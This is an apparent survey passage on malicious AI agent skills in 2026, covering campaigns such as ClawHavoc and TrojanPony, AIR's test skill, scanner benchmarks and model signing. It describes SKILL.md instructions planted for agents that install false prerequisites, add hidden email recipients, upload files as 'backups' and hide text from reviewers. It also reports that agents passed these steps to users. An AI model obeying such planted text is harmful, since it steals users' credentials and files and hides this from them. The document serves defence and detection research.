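An agent reads a skill to learn how to do a job and usually follows its instructions, whereas it reads a tool's description to decide whether to call the tool. In 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious skills that looked like ordinary add-ons for summarising videos, tracking cryptocurrency or writing code. Some were close copies of skills that people already used.

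### Why skills suit disguise

A skill's instructions are in a text file, normally called SKILL.md. The documentation of a normal software package is only for people, but an agent acts on this file, so an attacker can do harm with a sentence in it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, consider writing a malicious skill closer to writing a phishing email than to writing an exploit. A scanner that examines only the skill's scripts may miss the attack.

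Many legitimate skills also need risky things before they work, such as extra software, a login key or a page of outside documentation, so set-up instructions that include them don't look odd.

Skills run on the user's computer with the user's permissions. The author of a malicious skill gets those permissions when the user installs it, whereas an ordinary intruder first has to find a flaw that grants them. Unit 42 points out that the skill can also act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. The theft then looks like the customer's own session to the email or banking service.

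Skills arrived in the coding agent Claude Code in October 2025. By January 2026, two community directories, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, listed 98,380 of them. Both directories collected skills mainly by automatically gathering them from public GitHub projects and did not vet them, so an attacker could get a skill listed by publishing it in a public project. Liu and colleagues later counted about 1.2 million skills, 12.6 times the January total.

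### ClawHavoc, January–February

The first large campaign appeared in the last week of January on ClawHub, the skill registry for the agent OpenClaw. According to Secure Blink's timeline, attackers uploaded at least 14 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January, and more than 230 were on ClawHub and GitHub by 1 February. Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and a human researcher checked every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

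The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation with a list of "prerequisites" to install first. On Windows, the prerequisite was a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not open. On a Mac, the user had to copy a command from a web page and run it. The command displayed an official-looking address but fetched a program from a different one. The program, Atomic Stealer, steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and criminals sell it to one another for $500 to $1,000 a month. The malware was not in the skill's files, so a scan of them could at best have flagged the instructions.

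In a version that Trend Micro examined, the attackers wrote the false requirement in SKILL.md for the agent to read. The agent presented it to the user as a necessary step, and a window then asked for the user's password. Users who might have distrusted the request on a stranger's web page were now getting it from their own assistant.

Few of the skills relied on misspelled names. Koi found 29 with names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line program, meant to catch people who mistyped it. Most of the others were named after a task, including 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 34 trading bots for the prediction market Polymarket. The attackers uploaded many of these repeatedly with a few random characters at the end of the name. More than two dozen were called "youtube-summarize" followed by such characters. The repetition presumably made it more likely that a search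 would return one of the copies and that some would survive a clean-up. A detector that compares new names with popular ones would have missed most of these skills, because they imitated a kind of product rather than a particular one.

Six of the 341 worked differently. Two were Polymarket search tools with hundreds of lines of apparently working code. A single line deep inside gave the attacker control of the machine, but only when someone used the search, so a reviewer who checked only the installation would have missed it. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's settings file, which can hold login keys, to an outside address.

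By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count had risen to 824, just under 8% of the total. The newer disguises included PDF tools, coding agents and security scanners for skills.

Other companies' counts differ. Paubox reports 386 malicious skills in the same period, and Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender, which estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious. All of these companies sell security products, and they counted at different times while attackers were still uploading malicious skills.

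The number of victims is unknown, and none of these figures measures it. Paubox reports nearly 7,000 downloads of skills from one publisher, hightower6eu, but a ClawHavoc skill did its damage only after somebody followed the set-up instructions.

OpenClaw's creator responded on 2 or 3 February with a feature that let users report suspicious skills, but it relied on people noticing programs designed to steal passwords quietly. Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days* reported that ClawHub's maintainer admitted the registry could not be secured, and that most of the malicious skills were still online after the warning. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) describes a further response, a partnership with VirusTotal.

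### The 157 confirmed skills

Liu and colleagues collected their 98,380 skills from the two community directories in January, around when ClawHavoc began on ClawHub. They wanted a set of skills they could be certain were malicious, because earlier surveys had mostly counted suspicious features. One of these surveys flagged 26% of skills as risky but could not distinguish attacks from careless mistakes.

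The researchers searched in three stages. They first checked every skill for 14 warning signs, such as code that reads login keys or text meant to override the user's instructions, and used a language model to judge the text, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate for up to a minute in a sealed environment containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded which files it opened and where it sent data. In this stage, 762 skills did something suspicious. Finally, two researchers reviewed each of these and confirmed 157 as malicious.

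That is 0.16% of the skills, far below Koi's 12%. The difference comes mostly from single attackers. Excluding ClawHavoc, Koi's audit found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills confirmed as malicious in the study, and without that publisher the study's rate falls to 0.07%. A registry's infection rate seems to depend largely on whether someone has recently automated the production of fakes for it.

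The true number of malicious skills is certainly higher than the study's count of 157. The researchers re-examined 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed and judged 1.9%, or about eight, to be attacks they had missed. At that rate, they missed roughly 80 among all the unconfirmed candidates. A further 93% of the sample contained code that waits for some condition and had not run within the minute. Such code is often harmless, but some of these skills may be malicious. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills without warning signs.

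Liu and colleagues divide the 157 malicious skills into two main types. The 110 Data Thieves download and run code from outside, usually to steal passwords and keys. The 16 Agent Hijackers contain text that overrides the agent's rules. Another eight skills do both, and 23 do neither.

The two methods appeared together much less often than chance would predict, and the researchers conclude that attackers follow two distinct strategies. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because at least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves came from the one publisher with 85 skills, whose habits strongly affect any statistic about the whole set.

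That publisher mass-produced 85 skills, each imitating a different brand, in 15 industries from finance to healthcare. The visible parts were adapted to the brand, but 26 lines were identical in every skill, including "Your credentials, your choice" and a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. The same skills downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server. A directory could have found all 85 by comparing the skills it listed with each other, since honest publishers have little reason to repeat the same 26 lines under 85 brands.

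The Agent Hijackers wrote their instructions for the agent to read. One email skill told the agent to add a hidden recipient to messages without asking the user's permission or mentioning it to them. Anyone who opened the file would have seen its purpose at once, but its author was counting on nobody opening it. Another skill barred the agent from using its function for asking the user questions. A third took advantage of users who were trying to be careful by posing as a safety tool called AI Truthfulness Enforcer, and it declared its own rules impossible to bypass.

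Six more skills abused the agent's own software. One sent all requests meant for Anthropic's Claude models through the attacker's server, where the attacker could read every prompt and document.

The best disguise in the collection was probably the simplest, a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations with three lines added to the original 484. The attacker used those lines to tell the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. The text was 98.3% identical to the original, and it is reasonable for office software to make backups.

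Of the problems the researchers recorded, 84% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in scripts. The problems in SKILL.md include download commands written into the instructions as well as attempts to manipulate the agent, so a scanner for dangerous commands could catch many of them if it read that file. In 115 of the 157 skills, the researchers found behaviour that nothing in the description suggested.

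The directories had not found the skills on their own. They had removed or delisted 147 of them by the time the researchers submitted their paper, and later dealt with the other ten.

### AIR's test, June

In June the security company AIR tested how far a skill could get if it contained nothing malicious when reviewers and scanners checked it. AIR presented the skill, brand-landingpage, as a way to build a web page with Stitch, a real Google design tool, and aimed it at people without technical training.

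According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR needed two signs of trustworthiness for the skill, a clean scan and stars on GitHub, which users award to projects they like. It got the stars by submitting the skill to an existing collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars. The collection's maintainer accepted it after a few days, and anyone who looked up the skill then saw the whole collection's stars, which were genuine. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

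The scanners, which included products from Cisco and NVIDIA, found nothing wrong because they examined only the files in the skill's package, and the set-up instructions were on a linked web page. AIR controlled the link's address, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script.

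Hoppe (2026) found the submission, its review and the skill file on GitHub and went through the text line by line in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. The file tells the agent to trust the linked documentation over its own memory, install whatever is missing, spare the user the technical details and never display the login key. A conscientious programmer might write each of these instructions for a new and changing product, but together they gave AIR control over what the agent installed and made the user unlikely to hear about it. The only false detail was the web address, and few reviewers would know the correct one from memory.

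AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The company counted them using the skill's script, which did nothing except send the user's email address to AIR. This is a better measure than downloads, because an agent had to follow the new instructions to be counted. But the same person or a researcher's test machine could be counted more than once, and nobody outside AIR has confirmed the number. AIR was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills, so it had a commercial reason to report a large number.

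The experiment does not seem to have changed the collection that accepted the skill. Hoppe found the file still there on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report. ClawHub had acquired a detector for malicious skills, but The Hacker News notes that the security company Trail of Bits bypassed it three weeks before AIR's report.

AIR later looked for legitimate skills with the same weakness. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* says that AIR found 925 skills that took software or instructions from dead links, and that it gained control of about 134,000 agents by registering the abandoned addresses. Sequoia is an investor in AIR, and this figure too comes from AIR itself. Unit 42 had used essentially the same method with abandoned names on Hugging Face. The skills' developers had done nothing wrong except rely on addresses that later expired.

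Outside instructions are too common for a marketplace simply to ban them. AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from unverified sources, SiliconANGLE reports. Most of those sources are presumably harmless. Pinning an add-on to one version does not always help either, since AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin even when its version was pinned.

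### Fakes that agents find by themselves

AIR had to advertise its skill to people, but the security company Island describes a campaign in which agents could find the malicious projects themselves. Attackers published about 800 fake skills and MCP servers on GitHub, and several public registries listed them. When a user asked for a new ability, an agent could find one of these projects, treat its description as genuine documentation and pass the installation steps on to the user. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all suggested malicious projects without being given a link.

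Island calls this AgentBaiting. Searching keeps an agent from inventing an address, but it does not protect against a convincing fake among the results.

### Clones armed later, and hidden instructions

In August, Zenity reported that attackers were cloning existing skills and later adding code to steal login details, a rug pull like that of the counterfeit Postmark server. One family of these skills had been downloaded 1.7 million times, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

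The 1.7 million figure counts downloads, although the headline refers to "victims". Someone who downloaded a clone before the attacker changed it, and never updated it, would have a working skill and no malware. The figure is therefore an upper limit on exposure to that family, and far fewer people may have lost anything.

In October, VirusTotal published two analyses based on 35,878 submitted skills. One, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), concerns text that the agent reads but a human reviewer does not see. A skill's author can put an instruction in a comment, which a web page omits when it displays the file, or write it in invisible characters. The earlier study of 157 skills found 16 instances of such hidden text.

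In MITRE's terms this is obfuscation, but the visible part of the file still has to pass for a legitimate skill, or nobody would install it. Reviewers can catch this by reading the raw text if their software shows invisible characters. The size of VirusTotal's collection does not indicate how common such skills are, because people tend to submit files they already suspect.

### TrojanPony, November

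OpenClaw users were still a target in the autumn. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a count by the security company Acronis on 10 November. The count is lower than Koi's from February, which probably reflects different methods and periods more than any improvement.

On 26 November AIR described a campaign it called TrojanPony. Since July, an attacker had been publishing copies of popular skills for coding agents, among them ponytail and andrej-karpathy-skills, often with "improved" added to the name. The added word made an unfamiliar publisher and altered files seem normal, because honest programmers often publish modified copies of each other's work. A copy could do everything the original did while also installing a program that steals passwords and keys from Windows computers.

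A genuine program helped start the malware. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), each fake skill contained the updater for the text editor Notepad++, renamed to suit the skill. The updater had a valid digital signature from its publisher. Such a signature covers a file's contents, so it remains valid when the file is renamed or moved.

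Like most Windows programs, the updater loads some of its functions from a separate file, called a library, which it finds by name. The attacker put a malicious library with the expected name in the same folder, and the updater loaded it without checking who had made it. A security tool that checked the updater would correctly find it signed and unaltered, because the harmful code was in the library, which the signature did not cover.

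The attack then used more familiar disguises. The library set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore certain folders, then installed the final program under the name of a standard part of Windows. In November the attacker also padded the library with filler to make the file as a whole look less random, because encrypted malware looks like random data, which some scanners treat as suspicious.

When AIR published its report, one of the fakes was still listed on skills.sh, a directory that displays the results of outside security audits. It had a "PASS" result from all three audits. Unlike AIR's own test skill, which scans also failed to catch, this one had the malicious file in its package. A ban on Windows programs and libraries in skills would have blocked it, but also some legitimate skills.

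AIR found the kit in 487 public GitHub projects, but the number of counterfeit skills was smaller. The figure includes 413 forks, which are copies any GitHub user can make with a click, and a fake version of the game GTA VI. Another 20 were one developer's real projects, to which the attacker had added the kit with a stolen access key. One of them had 3,300 stars. The attacker didn't need to disguise these projects because their names, histories and popularity were genuine.

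The attacker's original account no longer exists, yet the forks kept the files available. How many people ran them is unknown.

### Comparing the disguises

The table compares the five best-documented cases by method of deception. "None known" means the method has no known role in that case.

| Case | Names | Popularity | Review gap | Text written for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | 29 near-copies of ClawHub's own name, otherwise plausible names for tasks | None known | Malware was on outside pages | In the version Trend Micro examined |
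| The 157 confirmed skills | 85 imitated brands | None known | 118 downloaded and ran outside code | 24 overrode the agent's rules |
| AIR's test | Web address resembling that of a Google product | Stars of the collection that accepted it | Linked page changed after approval | Instructions to trust the page and not trouble the user |
| Zenity's cloned skills | Copies of existing skills | One family had 1.7 million downloads, not known to be faked | Malicious code came later | None known |
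| TrojanPony | "Improved" versions of popular skills | Automated accounts and hijacked projects | Not needed, since the malicious file was in the package | None known |

Names mattered in all five cases, usually because they were plausible and rarely because they were misspelled. Four cases used the review gap, and three used text aimed at the agent, or four if VirusTotal's hidden instructions are included. Borrowed or faked popularity clearly played a part in only two, perhaps because many people install a skill for a task without checking its popularity, or because an agent chooses it for them.

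Five cases are enough for at most a rough ranking, and they are not a fair sample. AIR designed its test around the review gap, and security companies publicise the attacks they say their products stop. Simple fakes that a scanner catches on the first day rarely get their own report.

The marketplaces responded mostly with removals. The two community directories took down the 157 skills after researchers identified them, and GitHub no longer hosts TrojanPony's first account. ClawHub made more lasting changes by adding a reporting feature and a detector and partnering with VirusTotal. But to catch AIR's web page or Zenity's clones, a marketplace would have to rescan each skill whenever it changed and keep monitoring the pages the skill links to, which may belong to anyone.

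## How well scanners detect disguised skills, 2026

The TrojanPony fake that passed three audits on skills.sh shows that scanners can fail, but not how often. In 2026, several groups measured this by assembling large collections of skills known to be malicious or benign. Most scanners either missed the majority of the malicious skills or flagged so many benign ones that a warning gave little evidence that a skill was malicious.

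### What each kind of detector can see

A signature scanner compares a skill's files with known malware or with fixed patterns, such as a suspicious web address. It is fast and rarely wrong about malware it recognises, but it misses new malware, and it has little to match when the attack is a plausible sentence in SKILL.md. VirusTotal works largely this way.

Code analysis examines what a script would do, for instance by tracing a password from the file that holds it to a network connection. It can catch malicious code that no antivirus company has seen before. But it does not interpret instructions in ordinary language, and simple versions flag harmless code. Liu and colleagues found that the rule-based version of Cisco's Skill Scanner flagged a standard Python function for text searches, sample login details in documentation and routine commands that clear temporary files.

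A language model can read the instructions and scripts together and judge whether they fit the skill's stated purpose. This is often difficult because legitimate skills contain many of the same requests as malicious ones. Like the model-file scanner DITTO, this type of detector is exposed to prompt injection.

A sandbox detector runs the skill in a sealed environment, as Liu and colleagues did in their survey. This lets it observe harmful code that the skill downloads or unpacks only during use. It finds nothing if the agent declines to follow the malicious instruction, the attacker's server is offline, or the skill is set to act only on a particular date. It is also much slower than the other methods.

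None of these detectors would have caught AIR's test skill at review, because the linked page was still harmless.

### MalSkillBench

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) tested twelve detectors on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Real attackers had published 703 of the malicious skills, and 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. The researchers had a language model write the other 3,214 because the real ones were too few and too similar.

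The generated skills cover every combination of attack type, harm and hiding method in the researchers' scheme. Attacks in code can do 9 kinds of harm and hide in 4 ways, attacks in instructions can do 15 kinds and hide in 3 ways, and attacks split between the two can do 9 kinds and hide in 3 ways:

9 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 108 combinations.

For each skill, the model used a popular legitimate skill and examples of real attacks to write a malicious version and a list of what that version should do, such as contact a particular server. The researchers' software then installed the skill in a coding agent inside a sealed container, made a request that suited the skill's advertised purpose, and recorded the resulting file access, programs and network connections. The skill entered the benchmark only if the software confirmed at least one of the expected actions. Otherwise the model received a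 description of the failure and tried again, up to three times. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Two researchers later checked 300 of them by hand and agreed with every label.

The check is weaker for attacks written as instructions, which often change only what the agent writes. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, mostly judged whether these attacks had worked, and an attack also passed the check if the agent noticed and refused it. Two of the detectors use the same model, so the benchmark may favour them slightly by including attacks that this model recognises easily.

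The table gives the results. Two products appear twice because they can run with or without a language model.

| Detector | Method | Recall | Benign skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, full | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 |
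| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 1,215 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 28.7% | 548 |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | Rules | 18.6% | 229 |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 244 |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 858 |

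Sentry's full scanner missed only 64 malicious skills but flagged nearly a quarter of the benign ones. VirusTotal flagged four benign skills but missed 3,093 malicious ones. Skill Security Scan flagged 21% of the benign skills and 9% of the malicious ones, so a skill it flagged was less likely to be malicious than one it didn't.

Attacks written as instructions were harder to detect than attacks in code. Recall fell from 99.2% on code to 74.8% on instructions for AI-Infra-Guard, and from 96.5% to 83.1% for Cisco's full scanner. Each caught only about a third of the skills that made an agent put biased or false content in its answers. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest detector also collapses on instruction attacks. In the detailed results, however, Sentry's full scanner has a recall of 97.6% on them, and its weakness is instead false alarms.

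Guo and colleagues also tested eleven tools designed for malicious software packages or for prompt injection. One flagged every skill in the benchmark. Pairing a package scanner with a prompt-injection detector did not help much. When a warning from either tool counted as a detection, the pairs with high recall flagged most of the benign skills. When both tools had to agree, most pairs missed nearly all the attacks. Neither kind of tool checks whether a skill's code matches its instructions.

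### Ranking the tools on real attacks

Guo and colleagues found that the scanners' ranking almost reversed when they counted only the 703 real attacks. VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9% and Snyk's from 28.7% to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 86.6% to 74.0%.

Nearly all the real attacks, 607 of them, asked for a false prerequisite, as the ClawHavoc skills did, and two accounts had published 569. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware, but only 3 of the 33 that stole login details directly. Guo and colleagues found the real skills through public reports, so antivirus companies had probably had time to add signatures for the malware. VirusTotal might do worse on a skill scanned on the day it was published.

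"Almost reversed" is a little too strong. The paper's figures for separate kinds of attack imply that Sentry's full scanner caught at least 92% of the real skills, which is still more than VirusTotal caught.

Neither ranking predicts how the tools would do on a marketplace next year. The full benchmark gives rare attacks about as much weight as common ones, and most of the real sample comes from a few campaigns. VirusTotal would have been a good choice against ClawHavoc, but a poor one against an attacker who uses harmful instructions instead of malware.

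### What a warning is worth

False alarms easily outnumber real finds when attacks are rare. *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argued that the false alarm rate therefore limits the performance of intrusion detectors. In Axelsson's example, a medical test is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

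Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged skill is malicious:

P(malicious | flagged) = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

Here p is the share of all skills that are malicious, r is the detector's recall and f is its false positive rate. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, so p is about 0.0016. For Sentry's full scanner, r is 0.984 and f is 0.234:

0.0016 × 0.984 / (0.0016 × 0.984 + 0.9984 × 0.234) ≈ 0.007.

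On a marketplace of 98,380 skills, Sentry would flag 154 of the 157 malicious skills and about 23,000 benign ones, so only about 0.7% of its warnings would be correct. At five minutes each, reviewing the flagged skills would take more than 1,900 hours. VirusTotal would flag 98 benign skills, and about 26% of its warnings would be correct, but it would catch only 34 malicious skills and miss the other 123. The survey probably missed some attacks, but even if the true number were twice as high, only 1.3% of Sentry's warnings would be correct.

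This calculation assumes that the benchmark rates also hold on the marketplace. The real attacks can be used to check the recall figures. VirusTotal's recall on those attacks was 87.9%, and at that rate 58% of its warnings would be correct. Sentry's result would hardly change, because nearly all of its warnings would be false alarms at any recall. The false positive rates matter more, but the real attacks can't be used to check them because that sample contains no benign skills.

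VirusTotal's false positive rate is the most doubtful figure. Guo and colleagues took their benign skills from the most downloaded ones on ClawHub, all of which had passed the registry's security screening, which includes VirusTotal. That selection may explain why VirusTotal flagged so few of them. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) looked at ClawHub more widely and found that VirusTotal had failed 4,421 of 12,213 skills, or 36.2%. If 8% of the skills were malicious, about the share Koi had reported in February, and VirusTotal caught them all, only 22% of the failures would have been correct. With the much lower share that Liu and colleagues found in their survey, less than 0.5% would have been correct. ClawHub may count merely suspicious results as failures, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but 26% is probably too optimistic.

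Other detectors' false positive rates also depend heavily on where the benign skills come from. One version of the detector in *LatentTriad* (2026) flagged 17 of 2,621 benign skills from MalSkillBench (0.6%) but 15 of 85 from two smaller collections (18%). *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines 13 public sources, found that trained detectors kept recall high by flagging many benign skills of unfamiliar kinds.

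The calculation agrees with the only direct check available. Liu and colleagues ran Cisco's rule-based scanner on their marketplace data and found that at most 1.1% of its warnings could have been right, even if it had caught every confirmed attack. The calculation, which uses the rates from MalSkillBench, puts the share of correct warnings at 0.6%.

### Scanners that disagree

If most warnings are false alarms, different scanners are likely to flag different skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh that all five had examined. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 6,032 of these were flagged by only one scanner, and just 33 by all five.

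*After the Party* (2026) reports a similar result for ClawHub, where three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) reports that even when scanners flag the same skill, they often describe different risks. A marketplace that hid every skill with a warning would lose nearly a third of the skills in the skills.sh comparison, but if it hid only those that all five scanners flagged, it would probably let most attacks through.

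Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners raise false alarms partly because they examine a skill without the project it belongs to. A command that deletes files, for example, looks less alarming in a project for managing servers. For 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 classifier had flagged as serious, the researchers had a language model compare the skill with its GitHub project's code and documentation. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious, and the comparison cost about one cent per skill.

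Two reviewers then inspected 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all benign, but with a sample this small, as many as 15% of the flagged projects could still have been malicious. The method also counted a case as suspicious only if the project itself looked suspicious, so it could easily miss an attack like TrojanPony, which put malware into a developer's genuine projects.

### Reading only the important passages

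A language model that reads a whole skill can overlook a harmful line among pages of ordinary documentation. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé therefore use a small model to choose which passages a larger one should judge (*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, 2026). They reason that an agent will follow a malicious instruction only if the instruction attracts its attention, which is the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes text.

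The small model reads the whole skill with a prompt that asks it to work out how the agent should behave. For each token i, the detector calculates aᵢ, the average attention that the token receives, and then scores each passage s by adding up its tokens:

score(s) = sum of aᵢ over every token i in s.

The larger model checks only the five highest-scoring passages. In a laboratory test, these included the malicious passage for 86% of the malicious skills. However, at a strict setting that flagged none of the 120 benign skills, the complete detector caught only 11 of 21 malicious ones. In many of the misses, the larger model had received the malicious passage but classified it as harmless.

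Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces for about $34. Having the larger model read every skill in full cost about $76. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 skills that one or both methods had flagged. They judged 131 malicious and 27 benign, and classed 80 as security tools that are offensive by design but do not attack their user. They could not agree on the remaining 121.

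The paper reports that 83% of the warnings were right, but that figure excludes the security tools and the disputed skills. Of all 359 skills, 36% were definitely malicious, or 70% if every disputed one was too. Both figures are far higher than the 0.7% calculated for Sentry's scanner. The disputed cases also suggest that scanners may disagree partly because people do not agree on what counts as malicious.

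The new method caught 109 of the 131 malicious skills (83%), compared with 81 for full reading. Its advantage was largest among the 82 skills that disguised their purpose, where it caught 68 and full reading caught 37. One disguised skill was a stock-analysis tool that sent all its requests through the attacker's server. Another was presented as a tool for preparing a project for release, but it uploaded every file of passwords and keys it could find. These comparisons cover only skills that at least one of the two methods flagged, so the new method's recall across the marketplaces is unknown and could be much lower than 83%.

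### Watching what a skill does

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, built a sandbox detector that tracks where sensitive data goes and ignores a skill's appearance. When the agent or a script tries to read a private key, the sandbox replaces the key with a unique label. If that label reaches an unapproved server, something must have sent the file's contents there. The detector also marks any file written by a program that has read marked data, so encoding or compressing the data does not hide it. A second rule flags skills that write outside permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources. The agent also has to carry out any new instructions a skill creates while it runs.

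The sandbox detector caught 97% of the attacks in a laboratory benchmark, with a false positive rate of 2%. Without the labels, the false positive rate rose to 16%, because many legitimate skills read a sensitive file or use the network without sending the file anywhere. Most malicious skills got past most existing scanners after being rewritten or repackaged without changing what they did, but these changes hardly affected the sandbox detector.

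The detector's recall was 87% on real attacks from MalSkillBench. Most misses occurred because the agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it. In others, the attack needed an unavailable server or login key, and a few ran out of time. The 87% excludes 81 of the 703 real attacks, which Ji and colleagues could not reproduce in the sandbox. Counting those as misses would lower recall to 77%.

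If malicious skills are as common as Liu and colleagues found, about 7% of this detector's warnings would be right. That is ten times the figure for Sentry's scanner, but it relies on a false positive rate measured on only 50 benign skills, each tested in three versions. The detector also takes 153 seconds per skill, so one machine would need 174 days to check 98,380 skills. A registry could reduce this to 41 days by running Sentry's scanner first and sending only the flagged skills to the sandbox. If the two detectors' errors were independent, about a quarter of the final warnings would be right.

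### Combining the evidence

In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (November 2026), Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues combined rules, a sandbox and language models in one detector. The agent in their sandbox refuses dangerous steps but records what the skill asked it to do. If the detector can trace such a request to the skill's own files, the request counts as evidence even though nothing harmful happened. This should help detect the attacks that Ji and colleagues missed because the agent did not act on them. A group of language models then weighs the evidence and gives a verdict.

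The researchers tested the detector on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, and repeated the test with some of the evidence removed.

| Evidence given to the language models | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files only | 54 | 21 |
| Files and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox records | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox records helped most. Adding only the rule matches cut false alarms but nearly halved the number of attacks caught. The rules were general ones for malware and suspicious code, and many matches are weak evidence of an attack. One of the rule collections, run separately on the same skills, averaged 106 alerts per benign skill and 60 per malicious one.

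Without a language model, Cisco's scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills in this test and flagged 33 of the benign ones. With a small language model, it caught 68 and flagged 40. The new detector also caught 68 but flagged only 5 benign skills. However, its main language model was about 15 times larger than the one Cisco's scanner used, so the comparison does not show how much combining evidence contributed to the drop in false alarms.

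The test was also small. Five false alarms among 60 skills are consistent with an actual false positive rate of about 3% to 18%. If malicious skills are as common as Liu and colleagues found, a rate in that range means that between 0.7% and 5% of the detector's warnings would be right. Most of the benign skills in the collection the test drew on came from a public list that the researchers had not checked for malware.

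## Proving origin and limiting damage, 2025–2026

Two kinds of defence do not require anyone to recognise a disguise. Establishing an artifact's provenance lets a user check who published it and whether it has changed. Confinement limits what an artifact or an agent can do, so a successful disguise causes less harm.

### From a signature to a check

SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, or fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A publisher could post a hash on the model's page for users to compare with the hash of their download, but an attacker who can replace the model on that page can probably replace the posted hash too.

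A digital signature avoids this problem because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, explained that nothing on sites such as Hugging Face showed whether an uploaded model was the one its developers had meant to release. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) described the signature format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

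Suppose that a lab wants to release a model with three files: the weights, the settings and the rules for splitting text into tokens. The tool calculates the hash h of each file and makes a list:

M = (name₁, h(file₁)), (name₂, h(file₂)), (name₃, h(file₃)).

The lab signs M, so one signature covers all three files. The signature goes into a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

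Users also need to know that the key belongs to the lab. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing service Sigstore, recommends that the lab's training system log in to the service and obtain a certificate that links the key to the lab's identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, so the lab has no permanent key for a thief to steal.

Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record that allows additions but no unnoticed changes. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs until only one is left, called the root. For four entries a, b, c and d:

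root = h(h(h(a), h(b)), h(h(c), h(d))).

To prove that a is in the log, Sigstore supplies h(b) and h(h(c), h(d)). Anyone can combine these with h(a) and check whether the result matches the published root. In a log with a million entries, a proof needs only about 20 hashes. Altering an old entry would change the root.

A user who downloads the model runs a program that recalculates the three hashes and compares them with M. The program then checks the signature, the identity in the certificate and the proof from the log. If an attacker has swapped the weights, their hash no longer matches the one in M. If the attacker has also changed M, the signature fails. If the attacker signs the changed M, the signature is valid, but the certificate carries the wrong identity.

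The user has to tell the program which identity to expect. If a user had believed that OpenAI published models as "Open-OSS" and entered that name, a signed copy of the counterfeit Privacy Filter would have passed.

The log lets a company notice if a rogue employee signs and releases a model in the company's name, provided that someone is watching the log. Sigstore's claim that the log stops such a release is too strong, because the log would accept the employee's signature like any other.

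### Who signs and who checks

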